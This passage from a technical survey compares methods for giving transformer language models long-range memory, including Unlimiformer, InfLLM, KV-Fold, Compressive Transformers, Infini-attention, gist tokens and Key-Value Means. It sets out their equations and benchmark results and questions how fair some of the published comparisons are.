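| 4,600 | 0 | 0 | 62.8 | 46.9 |
| 9,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 45.7 |
| 18,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy falls to zero once the answer has left the cache, but perplexity stays stable and so doesn't reflect the loss. Stacked layers evidently didn't relay the information through the tokens in between, though in principle they could have. The sinks hold only the first four tokens of the text, so they can't supply it either.

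### Unlimiformer: one index for every head

*Unlimiformer* (Bertsch, Alon and colleagues, 2023) uses a memory to recover text that would otherwise be dropped from long inputs to encoder-decoder models. In these models, an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output, and every decoder layer attends to the encoder's final hidden states. Unlimiformer runs the encoder over overlapping chunks of the input, so no chunk exceeds the trained window. It keeps the hidden states from the middle half of each chunk, which have context on both sides. Each decoder head then attends only to its best matches among all the stored states.

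Each head has its own key and value matrices, so storing keys and values directly would require two stores per head. A decoder with six layers of twelve heads would need 144. Bertsch and colleagues avoided this by changing the order of multiplication. With a decoder state $h_d$ and an encoder state $h_e$ written as rows, the score before scaling is

$$q\cdot k=(h_dW_q)(h_eW_k)^\top=(h_dW_qW_k^\top)\,h_e^\top$$

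On the right, the key matrix acts on the query, and the stored vector is the plain hidden state. For example, take

$$h_e=(3,1),\qquad q=h_dW_q=(1,2),\qquad W_k=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Attention usually multiplies the hidden state $h_e=(3,1)$ by $W_k$ to get the key $h_eW_k=(5,1)$, whose dot product with the query $q=(1,2)$ is $5+2=7$. Multiplying the query by $W_k^\top$ instead gives $qW_k^\top=(1,4)$, whose dot product with $h_e$ is also 7. Since each head's key matrix is applied to the query, the stored hidden states stay the same, and a single index can serve every head in every decoder layer. After the search, each head computes values for the few states it retrieved. With 1,024 16-bit numbers per state, a million tokens take up about 2 GB.

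Bertsch and colleagues added this to BART, a small model with a 1,024-token window that they had trained in the ordinary way to summarise documents. On government reports, its ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, rose from 48.7 to 49.7. Letting the decoder attend to every input token instead of only the best matches lowered the score to 45.8, so choosing which tokens to attend to also mattered. On whole books, averaging 143,000 tokens, ROUGE-1 fell slightly, from 36.4 to 35.5, but the summaries mentioned 21.9% of the people, places and other entities in the human-written ones, up from 10.0%. Training with retrieval improved the results further, to 56.6 on the government reports.

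Most current language models have only a decoder, and the algebra does not carry over to them directly. Each of their layers attends to its own hidden states, so each layer needs a separate index. Rotary encoding also puts a rotation between the two matrices:

$$q\cdot k=h_iW_q\,R_{j-i}\,W_k^\top h_j^\top$$

The rotation depends on each stored token's position, so one transformed query can't serve all the stored tokens unless the software assigns them the same distance. Ahrabian, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adaptation of Unlimiformer for Decoder-Only Transformers*, made several modifications to work around this. In summarisation, the modified system performed on par with a model with twice the context length.

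Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *CoMem*, found another way to store one state per token in a decoder-only model. They run each chunk of a document through the first 12 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers and keep the resulting hidden states. When a question arrives, the model runs it and the states of the selected chunks through the remaining 24 layers. They also train a small adapter for the upper layers to read the stored states, so the method still requires some training.

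### Extended Mind Transformers: retrieval in most layers

Klett and Ahle adapted the Memorizing Transformer to work without further training. For each token, every head retrieves the few stored keys with the highest cosine similarity to its query, and attends to them and the local tokens in a single softmax.

The best positions for the retrieved tokens depended on the model. For models that use ALiBi, an encoding that lowers each attention score in proportion to distance, it was best to place all the memories one position away from the local text. For models with rotary encoding, it was best to leave the retrieved keys unrotated. This is equivalent to placing them all at position zero, so they appear no farther away than the start of the local text.

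The memory also had to be available in most layers. Results were much worse when only the last half or third of the layers could retrieve from it, especially on fact-finding tasks. Wu and colleagues needed just one memory layer, but they trained their model to use it. An unmodified model has not been trained to route all its long-range lookups through a single layer.

In rotary models, it was also crucial to delete beginning-of-text and end-of-text tokens from the memory. These tokens often act as attention sinks, so many searches would probably return them if they were kept.

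With three retrieved tokens per query, the memory lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.21 to 6.09 for inputs of 2,560 tokens, and from 6.48 to 6.14 for inputs of 8,704. Klett and Ahle also tested fact retrieval on Wikipedia articles in which they had replaced the true answers with false ones, so the model couldn't rely on what it had memorised in training. Their method beat the best alternatives by 6% on average.

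### InfLLM: blocks and representative tokens

Searching for single tokens in every head of every layer is expensive. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfLLM*, divided the distant text into blocks, as Landmark Attention does, but represented each block by a few of its own tokens instead of a trained landmark. InfLLM gives each token $m$ a score based on how well its key matches the queries of the next $L$ tokens, where $L$ is the length of the local window:

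$$r_m=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}q_{m+j}\cdot k_m$$

The highest-scoring tokens represent the block. InfLLM sums the dot products between the current queries and each block's representative keys, then retrieves the blocks with the highest totals. The model attends to these blocks, the local window and the first tokens of the text, which serve as sinks. InfLLM assigns the same distance, $L$, to every token beyond the local window. This method needs no training, but it chooses the representatives before the question arrives. If no nearby tokens attended to some detail, the block's representatives may not reflect it.

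Xiao, Zhang and colleagues tested InfLLM on ∞-Bench, a collection of tasks with an average length of 145,000 tokens. Three of the seven tasks ask for a planted number or string, and the other four are multiple-choice questions, open questions, summaries and a mathematical search. Averaging the two groups separately gives:

| Model | Method | Three retrieval tasks | Four other tasks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
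| Mistral-7B | Unmodified, 32,000-token window | 24.1 | 26.0 | 25.2 |
| Mistral-7B | StreamingLLM | 19.2 | 23.2 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-7B | InfLLM | 97.6 | 27.7 | 57.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Unmodified, 8,000-token window | 7.5 | 26.5 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | StreamingLLM | 5.7 | 24.2 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | InfLLM | 68.0 | 27.8 | 45.0 |

InfLLM more than doubled the overall scores, almost entirely through the retrieval tasks. On the other four tasks, it beat the unmodified models by less than two points, although those models could read only a fraction of each text. Even retrieval was unreliable. In looking up one entry in a long list of keys and values, InfLLM scored 96.8 with Mistral-7B but only 5.0 with Llama-3-8B.

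### KV-Fold: carrying the whole cache

*KV-Fold* (Nadali, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the search. It feeds a text to the model in chunks of 256 tokens. For each chunk, the model attends to the cached keys and values of all earlier chunks, then adds the new chunk's keys and values to the cache. Position numbering continues from one chunk to the next, and nothing in the cache is compressed or dropped.

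Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B found all 152 hidden numbers in needle tests with texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. In a direct comparison at 128,000 tokens, KV-Fold found 11 of 12 numbers, while StreamingLLM, with a cache of 1,024 tokens, found only the three in the preceding chunk. StreamingLLM's perplexity was only moderately worse, at about 14.3 compared with 11.7, and it finished in 22 seconds instead of 166.

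The retrieval result is not very surprising. Tokens attend only backwards, so reading a text in chunks with a complete cache should give the same result as reading it in one pass, apart from rounding errors. However, Nadali and colleagues measured a small difference in loss, which levelled off after the first few chunks and hardly shrank when they used far more precise arithmetic. They interpret it as a shift to a slightly different but stable way of attending. Nothing in the attention formula would cause such a shift, so a difference between the two implementations seems a more likely cause.

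KV-Fold needs less working memory than a computation that holds all the attention scores at once, but standard attention software also avoids holding them all. KV-Fold doesn't reduce the total computation, and the cache still grows with every token, reaching 17 GB at 128,000 tokens. Since Llama-3.1-8B's trained window is also 128,000 tokens long, the experiments don't show that the method lets a model handle text longer than its trained window.

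### Oskin's design: a word index and a far window

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) built a complete system around two unmodified models: Mistral-7B, trained with a context window of 32,768 tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B, trained with one of 131,072. The system runs on a modified version of llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models.

The design depends on a measurement of how much a distant key's position matters. Oskin moved the stored keys of Mistral-7B to false positions in 25 different ways, including putting every distant key at the same position. The model still found a hidden number in all 7,500 trials. Moving the number's keys 60,000 tokens away, almost twice the trained range, reduced accuracy to 96%, and moving them 100,000 tokens away reduced it to 21%. Software can therefore place a distant passage almost anywhere inside the trained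 range. The order of the words within the passage survives because the keys and values already encode it from when the model first processed the passage.

The system handles a long document and a question as follows:

1. The model reads the document with a local window of about 8,000 tokens at their true positions. It also keeps the attention sink and the first 128 tokens of the document in view.
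2. When a token leaves the local window, the system copies its keys and values, unchanged, to the computer's main memory, which is much larger than the GPU's.
3. The system builds an index of rare words. A word qualifies if its tokens are improbable enough given their frequency in the document so far, with a total surprisal, or negative log probability, above 15. Two tokens with a probability of 1/2,000 each would just qualify, at 15.2. The index records the last 16 occurrences of each word and the sentences around them.
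4. When the question arrives, the system looks up its rare words, along with the 32 rarest words from the most recent 4,096 tokens. It ranks the sentences it finds by the total surprisal of the words they match.
5. It places the best sentences in a "far window" of 16,384 slots just beyond the local window, turning each key from its old position to its new one. Whatever space is left goes to sentences from earlier requests and then to the most recent text outside the local window.
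6. Only then does the model process the question and start its answer.
7. If the model writes a rare word in its answer, the system looks that up too. It then goes back to the start of the question and has the model process the question and the partial answer again, with the new sentences in view.

Suppose a novel mentions early on that Marie hid a Vermeer in a barn in Lyon, and 700,000 tokens later the reader asks where the Vermeer is. The system finds "Vermeer" in its index and places the sentence perhaps 10,000 tokens before the question. A question about "the stolen picture" would match nothing in the index, and Oskin found that these models rarely recover a distant passage from a description anyway.

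The order of steps 5 and 6 is essential when the document contains similar passages. In one experiment, Mistral-7B had to find one of several codes, each introduced by a different name. It gave the correct code in 75 of 81 cases when the right sentence became visible just before the name in the question, and in none when the sentence became visible just after it. The model evidently connects the name with the passage while it processes the name, so a passage that arrives later has no effect until the model processes the question again, which is also the reason for step 7.

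As the window moves through a long document, the system has to move the sink with it, about 8,100 times over a million tokens. Each move rounds the sink's key slightly, and the errors add up. At a million tokens, Mistral-7B found 9 of 16 hidden numbers when the system kept moving the same copy of the key, and all 16 when it rotated a fresh copy of the original each time.

### Needles and two-step questions

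Oskin tested the system on 100 documents for each task and length. The first task hides one code in the document. The second hides three and asks for one of them by name. In the third, a sentence in the recent text connects the name in the question to another name, and a distant sentence gives the code that belongs to that second name. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 100:

| Model | Length | Method | One code | One of three codes | Two steps |
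|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | Oskin's design | 99 | 88 | 66 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | Full attention | 99 | 93 | 91 |
| Mistral-7B | 128,000 | Oskin's design | 100 | 93 | 59 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 million | Oskin's design | 100 | 99 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,000 | Oskin's design | 99 | 96 | 87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,000 | Full attention | 100 | 98 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,000 | Oskin's design | 100 | 94 | 92 |
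| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,000 | Full attention | 100 | 87 | 92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,000 | Local window alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 million | Oskin's design | 100 | 100 | – |

With full attention, Mistral-7B found nothing at 128,000 tokens, four times its trained range, so the system did something the unmodified model cannot do. But these tests suit a word index very well. The question always repeats the rare word that introduces the code, so the search is very unlikely to fail.

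Mistral-7B did much worse on the harder, two-step questions with Oskin's system than with full attention. At 32,000 tokens, it produced the connecting name in 95 of 100 cases with full attention, but in only 75 with the local window alone and 73 with Oskin's system. The model was already failing at the first step, and the sentence needed for that step was in the recent text, so the distant memory was not the main cause. Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens wrote down the connecting name in only 52 cases but got 92 codes right, so it often didn't need to state the first step.

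### RULER and speed

RULER is a benchmark of 13 long-context tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B at 128,000 tokens, Oskin's system scored 70.8, full attention 69.9 and the local window alone 14.8. A plain window of 24,576 tokens, as large as the local and far windows together, scored 21.9, so the system's advantage came from choosing the right text rather than attending to more of it.

The system nearly tied with full attention overall, but it did better on the needle tests and worse on the other tasks. On the eight variants of the needle test, it averaged 88 and full attention averaged 82, possibly because each of its queries attends to about 25,000 keys instead of 128,000, which reduces distraction. On the other five tasks, it averaged 44 and full attention averaged 51. It trailed by the most on tracking a chain of variable assignments (62 compared with 82) and on one of the two question-answering tasks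 (41 compared with 60).

On Mistral-7B at 32,000 tokens, the system scored lower overall, at 67.8 compared with 75.5. It lost about 20 points on finding the most frequent words in a text, which can't be done from a few retrieved sentences, and about 20 on finding one item among many similar ones. Oskin attributes the second loss to the recent text that fills the unused slots, since it often contains the wrong items. Full attention also includes those items, so this can't be the whole explanation.

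Oskin did not run InfLLM on the same tasks, so it is unclear whether the word index finds better passages than a search with the model's own keys.

At 128,000 tokens, the system read text 1.85 times as fast as the unmodified program and generated it 1.65 to 1.68 times as fast, because each token attends to far fewer others. On Llama-3.1-8B at 32,000 tokens, where there is less attention computation to save, it was 8 to 9% slower. On a single H200 GPU, it read a million tokens in about two minutes and then generated 149 tokens per second. The stored keys and values took up about 130 GB of main memory.

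## What is lost when old states are compressed?

Oskin's system keeps the keys and values of every token. A compressed memory instead replaces old states with fewer vectors or with a single matrix. This saves space and reduces the data read for each query, but the model can't recover the original states. The loss barely affects average perplexity but is much clearer when the model has to repeat something exactly.

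### Two queues

Transformer-XL discards its oldest hidden states when its memory is full. Rae, Potapenko and colleagues (2019), in *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling*, compressed them instead. Their Compressive Transformer gives every layer two queues, one for ordinary states and one for compressed ones. After each segment of $L$ tokens, the layer updates the queues as follows:

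1. It adds the $L$ new hidden states to the first queue and removes the $L$ oldest.
2. A compression function turns the removed states into $L/c$ vectors, where $c$ is the compression rate.
3. The layer adds these vectors to the second queue. If that queue is full, it drops the oldest vectors for good.

With segments of three tokens, six places in each queue and $c=3$, every segment adds one compressed vector. The first queue covers the last six tokens, and the second covers the 18 before those. New tokens attend to both queues and to their own segment in a single softmax.

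A Transformer-XL with $\ell$ layers and $n$ stored states per layer can reach back $\ell n$ tokens and computes about $L^2+Ln$ scores per segment. For queues of $n_m$ ordinary and $n_{cm}$ compressed states, the two quantities become

$$\text{range}=\ell\,(n_m+c\,n_{cm}),\qquad \text{scores}\approx L^2+L\,(n_m+n_{cm})$$

Splitting the $n$ places equally and setting $c=3$ gives a range of $\ell(n/2+3n/2)=2\ell n$, so the model reaches twice as far with the same number of attention scores. This range is an upper limit, like the other receptive fields, and it doesn't measure how much of the distant text the compressed vectors preserve.

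### Training the compression function

Rae and colleagues tried several compression functions. Pooling replaces each group of $c$ states with their average or with the largest value of each component. A convolution multiplies each of the $c$ states by its own learned matrix and adds the results. A dilated convolution combines states that are farther apart. A fourth method keeps the states that have received the most attention and drops the rest.

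The convolutions need training, and the next-token loss is a poor way to do it. A compressed vector may not affect a prediction until many segments later, so the gradient would have to travel back through all of them. Rae and colleagues therefore tried two losses that the layer can compute immediately. The auto-encoding loss trains a second network $g$ to rebuild the old states from the compressed ones. The attention-reconstruction loss compares what the layer reads from each:

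$$\text{loss}_{\text{auto}}=\lVert \text{old}-g(f_c(\text{old}))\rVert,\qquad \text{loss}_{\text{att}}=\lVert \text{att}(h,\text{old})-\text{att}(h,f_c(\text{old}))\rVert$$

Here $f_c$ is the compression function, $h$ stands for the current hidden states, and $\text{att}$ is the layer's attention without positions. Suppose a group contains the states of "Lyon" and two commas, and the current queries attend only to "Lyon". The auto-encoding loss trains the function to preserve all three states, while the attention-reconstruction loss lets it discard the commas. Rae and colleagues had to stop this loss's gradients from reaching the rest of the model, which otherwise failed to learn.

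On enwik8, with the best compression rate for each method, the scores were:

| Compression function | Training | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Next-token loss | 0.996 |
| Max pooling | None | 0.986 |
| Convolution | Auto-encoding | 0.984 |
| Mean pooling | None | 0.982 |
| Most attended | None | 0.980 |
| Dilated convolution | Attention reconstruction | 0.977 |
| Convolution | Attention reconstruction | 0.973 |

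The Transformer-XL that Rae and colleagues trained for comparison scored 0.984. Two ways of compressing old states were therefore worse than discarding them, and three others were no better or only slightly better. The larger improvement came from the attention-reconstruction loss, which preserves what the current queries attend to. A detail that matters only for a question many pages later may therefore already be gone.

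### PG-19

Rae and colleagues also built PG-19, a dataset of texts long enough to test such memories. It contains 28,752 Project Gutenberg books published before 1919. The books average 69,000 words, compared with 3,600 for the articles in WikiText-103. The vocabulary is open, so each model can split the text into tokens in its own way. To keep scores comparable, Rae and colleagues recommend dividing the total loss by the number of words rather than tokens.

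By this measure, a 36-layer Compressive Transformer had a perplexity of 33.6 on the test books and a 36-layer Transformer-XL had 36.3. The first had 512 places in each queue and a compression rate of 2, and the second had an attention window of 1,024. The typical probability of the correct word was about 8% higher with compression. (The perplexities of 11 to 14 that Wu and colleagues report for the same books are per token, so they don't belong on this scale.)

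On WikiText-103, perplexity fell from 18.1 to 17.1, and the gain depended strongly on how common the word was:

| Occurrences in the training set | Transformer-XL | Compressive Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 61.2 | 55.9 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 188 | 158 |
| Fewer than 100 | 1,123 | 937 |

The typical probability the model gave to the rarest words rose by about 20%. Many rare words are names that an article repeats, so even a compressed record of earlier text seems to help the model predict that a name will appear again.

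Attention weights give weaker evidence. On enwik8, average attention generally fell as states got older, but it rose where the ordinary states end and the compressed ones begin. Rae and colleagues interpret this increase as a sign that the network learns to preserve important information. But each compressed vector stands for several tokens, so it would receive more attention than a single state anyway.

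### One matrix for everything

The Compressive Transformer still loses text once it leaves the second queue. *Leave No Context Behind* (Munkhdalai, Faruqui and Gopal, 2024) proposed Infini-attention, which uses a fixed-size memory that never drops an entry. It adds all old keys and values into one matrix per head.

Softmax attention weights token $j$ by the exponential of $q\cdot k_j$, so the model needs every key when a new query arrives. Linear attention replaces the exponential with the product $\sigma(q)\cdot\sigma(k_j)$, where $\sigma$ makes each component positive. Writing the vectors as rows, we can then move the query outside the sums:

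$$\frac{\sum_j \big(\sigma(q)\cdot\sigma(k_j)\big)\,v_j}{\sum_j \sigma(q)\cdot\sigma(k_j)}=\frac{\sigma(q)\,M}{\sigma(q)\cdot z},\qquad M=\sum_j\sigma(k_j)^\top v_j,\quad z=\sum_j\sigma(k_j)$$

The sums $M$ and $z$ don't depend on the query, so the model can compute them in advance and discard the keys and values. Infini-attention uses $\sigma(x)=x+1$ for positive $x$ and $e^x$ otherwise. After each segment, with its keys and values stacked in $K$ and $V$, it updates the memory:

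$$M\leftarrow M+\sigma(K)^\top V,\qquad z\leftarrow z+\sum_t\sigma(k_t)$$

A second version uses the delta rule. It first looks up what the memory already returns for the new keys, and stores only the difference:

$$M\leftarrow M+\sigma(K)^\top\Big(V-\frac{\sigma(K)M}{\sigma(K)z}\Big)$$

Each head mixes what it reads from the memory with ordinary attention over the current segment. The mix is set by a gate, which is one learned number per head, as in the Memorizing Transformer. The memory holds no position information, because the model applies its position encoding only after reading and updating the memory.

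With 128 components per key and value, $M$ and $z$ hold 16,512 numbers. A model with 12 layers of eight heads therefore stores 1.6 million numbers, however long the text is. Munkhdalai and colleagues count 183 million for a Memorizing Transformer with 65,000 tokens of memory and a Transformer-XL cache, 114 times as many.

### Two pairs that interfere

Suppose one segment of a novel establishes that Marie lives in Lyon, and a later one that Paul lives in Oslo. After applying $\sigma$, the key for Marie is (2, 1) and the key for Paul is (1, 2). The value for Lyon is (1, 0) and the value for Oslo is (0, 1). The memory after both segments is

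$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}(1,0)+\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}(0,1)=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad z=(3,3)$$

A query for Marie, also (2, 1), gives $(2,1)M=(5,4)$. Dividing by $(2,1)\cdot z=9$ gives (0.56, 0.44), which weights Lyon only slightly more than Oslo. Because the two keys overlap, each lookup also returns some of the other pair's value.

Softmax attention could separate these two keys almost perfectly if the model learned a longer query, because the exponential magnifies the difference between the scores. With the matrix, no query can raise Lyon's share above two thirds, because the larger component of Marie's key is only twice the corresponding component of Paul's.

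The delta rule changes the balance between the pairs:

| Query | Plain update | Delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| Marie | (0.56, 0.44) | (0.11, 0.44) |
| Paul | (0.44, 0.56) | (−0.11, 0.56) |

When the second pair arrives, the memory already returns Lyon for Paul's key, so the rule subtracts Lyon and adds Oslo. The memory then returns a cleaner answer for Paul, the newer pair, but a wrong one for Marie, the older pair.

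Keys that don't overlap don't interfere, but a head whose keys have 128 components can hold at most 128 of them. According to *Direct access attention* (2026), the number of pairs such a memory can hold before they interfere is proportional to the number of heads times the width of the keys. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) found in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* that beyond that point, recall declines smoothly as the number of pairs grows.

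### Was the perplexity comparison fair?

Munkhdalai and colleagues trained Infini-attention on PG-19 and on maths papers, and reported these perplexities per token:

| Model | Books | Maths papers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 11.88 | 2.42 |
| Memorizing Transformer, 65,000 tokens | 11.37 | 2.26 |
| Recurrent Memory Transformer | 13.27 | 2.55 |
| Infini-attention | 9.65 | 2.24 |
| Infini-attention with the delta rule | 9.67 | 2.23 |

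On these figures, a memory that stores less than a hundredth as many numbers outperforms an exact one. But the first two rows are identical to those Wu and colleagues published in 2022, so they apparently come from that paper and not from new training runs. Munkhdalai and colleagues did run the Recurrent Memory Transformer, which passes summary vectors from one segment to the next, and Infini-attention clearly outperformed it.

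The models have the same number of layers and heads and the same segment length of 2,048, but they differ in other ways:

| | Memorizing Transformer | Infini-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per training step | 131,072 | About 2.1 million |
| Training steps | 500,000 | Not stated |
| Learning-rate decay | Inverse square root | Cosine |
| Gradients through the memory | None | Across 16 segments |
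| Layers with the memory | 1 | 12 |

The first three rows concern training, and the last two concern the models' designs. If both models trained for the same number of steps, Infini-attention processed 16 times as many tokens.

The training recipe can change these scores considerably. *MELODI* (Chen, Hutchins and colleagues, 2024) retrained the older designs with cosine decay and let the Memorizing Transformer attend to its whole memory instead of the best 32 matches. With segments of only 512 tokens, the Memorizing Transformer's perplexity fell from the published 11.62 to 10.74 on books, and from 2.31 to 2.15 on maths papers, where it is now better than Infini-attention's.

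The tokenizer affects perplexity even more on books. Chen and colleagues' own model had perplexities of about 8.1, 10.4 and 11.4 on PG-19 with three vocabularies. Munkhdalai and colleagues don't name their tokenizer, and they report perplexity per token instead of per word.

Compared with Transformer-XL, an exact memory of 65,000 tokens lowered perplexity by 7% on maths papers and 4% on books. Infini-attention lowered it by 7% on maths papers and 19% on books. It is also hard to see why compression would help so much on books in particular. A different tokenizer or longer training could easily produce such a gap, so the comparison doesn't establish that Infini-attention predicts text better than an exact memory.

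*MELODI* is better evidence that moderate compression hardly raises perplexity, because Chen and colleagues trained all the models under the same settings. Their model compresses each window of 512 tokens into 64 key-value pairs in one middle layer, and carries 128 summary vectors per layer from window to window. It uses about an eighth as much memory as the Memorizing Transformer. Its perplexity on books was 10.44, compared with 10.62 for the Memorizing Transformer. On maths papers it was 2.11 compared with 2.14, and on web pages 17.53 compared with 17.37.

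### A number hidden in a million tokens

The best-known result for Infini-attention comes from the passkey task, a needle test that hides a number in filler text. Munkhdalai and colleagues added Infini-attention to a language model with a billion parameters and continued its training for 30,000 steps on inputs of 4,000 tokens. They then fine-tuned it on the passkey task for 400 steps on inputs of 5,000 tokens. On inputs of a million tokens, the version with the delta rule got every digit right, wherever the number was.

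Before the fine-tuning, the model succeeded only when the number was near the end of the text. At a million tokens, its accuracy was 97% near the end, 6% in the middle and 7% at the start. Munkhdalai and colleagues score individual tokens, so guessing would give about 10% if each digit is a token. The model evidently had to learn from the task which information to store.

They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to summarise whole books of up to 500,000 tokens. Its combined ROUGE score was 18.5, compared with 16.9 for BART with Unlimiformer, but BART is a much smaller model.

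### Two attempts at reproduction

Hugging Face's *A failed experiment* (2024) describes an attempt to extend Llama 3 8B's context window from 8,000 tokens to a million. The model failed to find a hidden number in any earlier segment. About 95% of its gates were close to 0.5, so nearly every head gave memory and local attention about equal weight. The team calculated that, with their learning rate, the parameter behind each gate could change by only 0.03 during the whole run, so a gate that started at 0.5 would end within 0.01 of that value.

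They raised the learning rate for the gates and went back to a model with 200 million parameters. This model always found the number when it was in the current segment, but never when it was in the previous one. They then removed weight decay, which pulls the gates towards 0.5, and trained with 16 short segments per input instead of four. The gates spread between 0 and 1, and the model sometimes recalled a number or a person's location from an earlier segment, but not reliably.

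Hugging Face concluded that results get worse the more often the model compresses its memory. This fits the two-pair example, since every segment adds more pairs to the same matrix. The team also mentions a bug in the attention output that went unnoticed because the loss kept falling, so the implementation may have contributed to the poor results. They don't describe any fine-tuning on the passkey task, and Google's model also failed on early numbers without it. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they seem to.

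Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Limits of Compressive Memory*, trained a model with 300 million parameters from scratch, with segments of 1,024 tokens. They then fine-tuned it on needle tests for 500 steps, along with a baseline that had no memory. The table shows the percentage of numbers found at different places in the text:

| Length | Model | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
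|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | Infini-attention | 61 | 96 | 99 | 69 | 1 |
| 4,096 | Baseline | 35 | 59 | 74 | 57 | 1 |
| 8,192 | Infini-attention | 29 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8,192 | Baseline | 25 | 74 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16,384 | Infini-attention | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16,384 | Baseline | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The memory improved results by up to 31 percentage points at 16,384 tokens. Results decline at greater lengths, and something other than compression must account for much of that decline. Huang and colleagues attribute it to repeated compression, but the baseline compresses nothing and fails at the same places. Both models also miss numbers at the very end of the text, which local attention should find without any memory.

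Their explanation for the limited benefit is more convincing. Half of their training documents had 418 tokens or fewer, so most fitted into a single segment and didn't train the model to use its memory. Munkhdalai and colleagues had continued training on books, maths papers and web pages of more than 4,000 tokens.

Lindqvist and Orvieto's results support the view that training is a large part of the problem. They studied related models with fixed-size matrix memories. A single layer trained directly to recall pairs retrieved 3,442 out of 4,096. Ordinary training produced much less of this ability, perhaps because only 1.7% of the tokens in their sample of web text completed a rare word pair that had appeared earlier in the same context.

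### Gist tokens

Another approach has the model itself summarize earlier text in gist tokens, which are special tokens that software inserts into the text. Each gist token attends to the tokens before it, and the model later keeps only the gist tokens' states. With a compression ratio of 4, one gist token replaces four ordinary tokens.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, trained several versions on Llama 3.1 8B. It worked best to spread the gist tokens evenly through the text and store their keys and values. These are the scores of that version on long texts:

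| Task | Full attention | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with retrieved documents | 61.8 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 53.1 |
| Questions about long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Learning from many examples | 62.3 | 70.6 | 68.1 | 36.4 |
| Summaries | 23.8 | 21.0 | 16.7 | 16.1 |
| Ranking documents by relevance | 39.9 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Exact recall | 93.9 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 11.9 |

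At a compression ratio of 4, question answering scores barely fell, while exact recall scores fell by more than half. Perplexity hardly reflected this loss. On mathematical text at the same ratio, it differed from that of full attention by only 0.1. Question answering may be less robust than it looks, because the model can answer some questions from what it learned in pretraining.

To find out what the gist tokens contained, Deng and colleagues trained a second copy of an 8-billion-parameter model to reconstruct the original text from them. It recovered 77% of the tokens at a ratio of 4, 40% at 8 and 10% at 32. They also identified three patterns in the errors:

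- **Lost by the boundary.** Predictions are worst at the start of a segment, where nearly everything in view is compressed. This resembles context fragmentation. Answers also got worse when the model had to start writing at such a point.
- **Lost if surprise.** Deng and colleagues inserted a sentence about a special food into documents about some subject. At a ratio of 8, the model recalled the food in 50.7% of cases if the sentence named the documents' subject, and in 35.8% if it named an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At a ratio of 4 there was almost no difference, so the model sacrifices unexpected details only when space is short.
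- **Lost along the way.** When the model had to copy an identifier of 32 characters, it often began correctly and then went wrong. Accuracy on the whole identifier was less than half of the accuracy on its first four characters. With full attention, the two were about the same.

Two changes to training reduced these errors. One adds a loss for reconstructing the original tokens from each gist token, and the other gives more weight to tokens that are hard to predict without the earlier segments. Together they raised exact recall from 40.6 to 62.1 at a compression ratio of 4, but only from 11.9 to 13.1 at a ratio of 32, which suggests that better training can't make up for too little space.

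### Key-Value Means: a memory that grows slowly

If space is the limit, a compressed memory can grow with the text, only more slowly than a full cache. Goldstein, Singhal and Cheah (2026), in *Key-Value Means*, built such a memory from rows that each hold one key and one value. The most recent blocks of 256 tokens stay uncompressed. When a block becomes too old, the layer deals with its tokens as follows:

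1. It compares each token's key with the keys of all existing rows and notes the highest similarity.
2. If the memory is due to grow, the tokens with the lowest similarities become new rows. These are the tokens least like anything already stored.
3. It merges every other token into the most similar row, by adding the token's key and value to those of the row. A learned gate sets how much each token contributes.

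The memory loses the differences between tokens merged into the same row. If "Lyon" and "Oslo" end up together, the row holds a blend of the two. Queries attend to the rows and the recent tokens in a single softmax, so a query can still put most of its attention weight on one row. Before attention reads the memory, the layer normalises the keys and scales each value back to the length it had when the row was new. The layer never merges anything into the first row, which serves as an attention sink.

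Goldstein and colleagues compared a fixed memory of 256 rows with one that grows as $16\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the length of the text. The second has about 1,450 rows at 8,192 tokens and 2,900 at 32,768, where a full cache would have 32,768. They trained models of 350 million parameters on texts of 8,000 tokens and gave them needle tests with two kinds of filler:

| Model | Repeated text, 8K | Repeated text, 32K | Essays, 8K | Essays, 16K | Essays, 32K |
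|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100.0 | 22.4 | 99.8 | 45.2 | 20.8 |
| 256 rows | 99.8 | 98.8 | 75.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| $16\sqrt N$ rows | 99.2 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 71.0 | 17.0 |

With repeated filler, 256 rows were enough even at four times the training length, because the same sentences merge into the same rows. Essays keep adding new content, which has to share rows with the needle. Full attention also fails beyond 8,000 tokens, so the training length explains part of the decline. But at 8,000 tokens, only the fixed memory had a serious problem.

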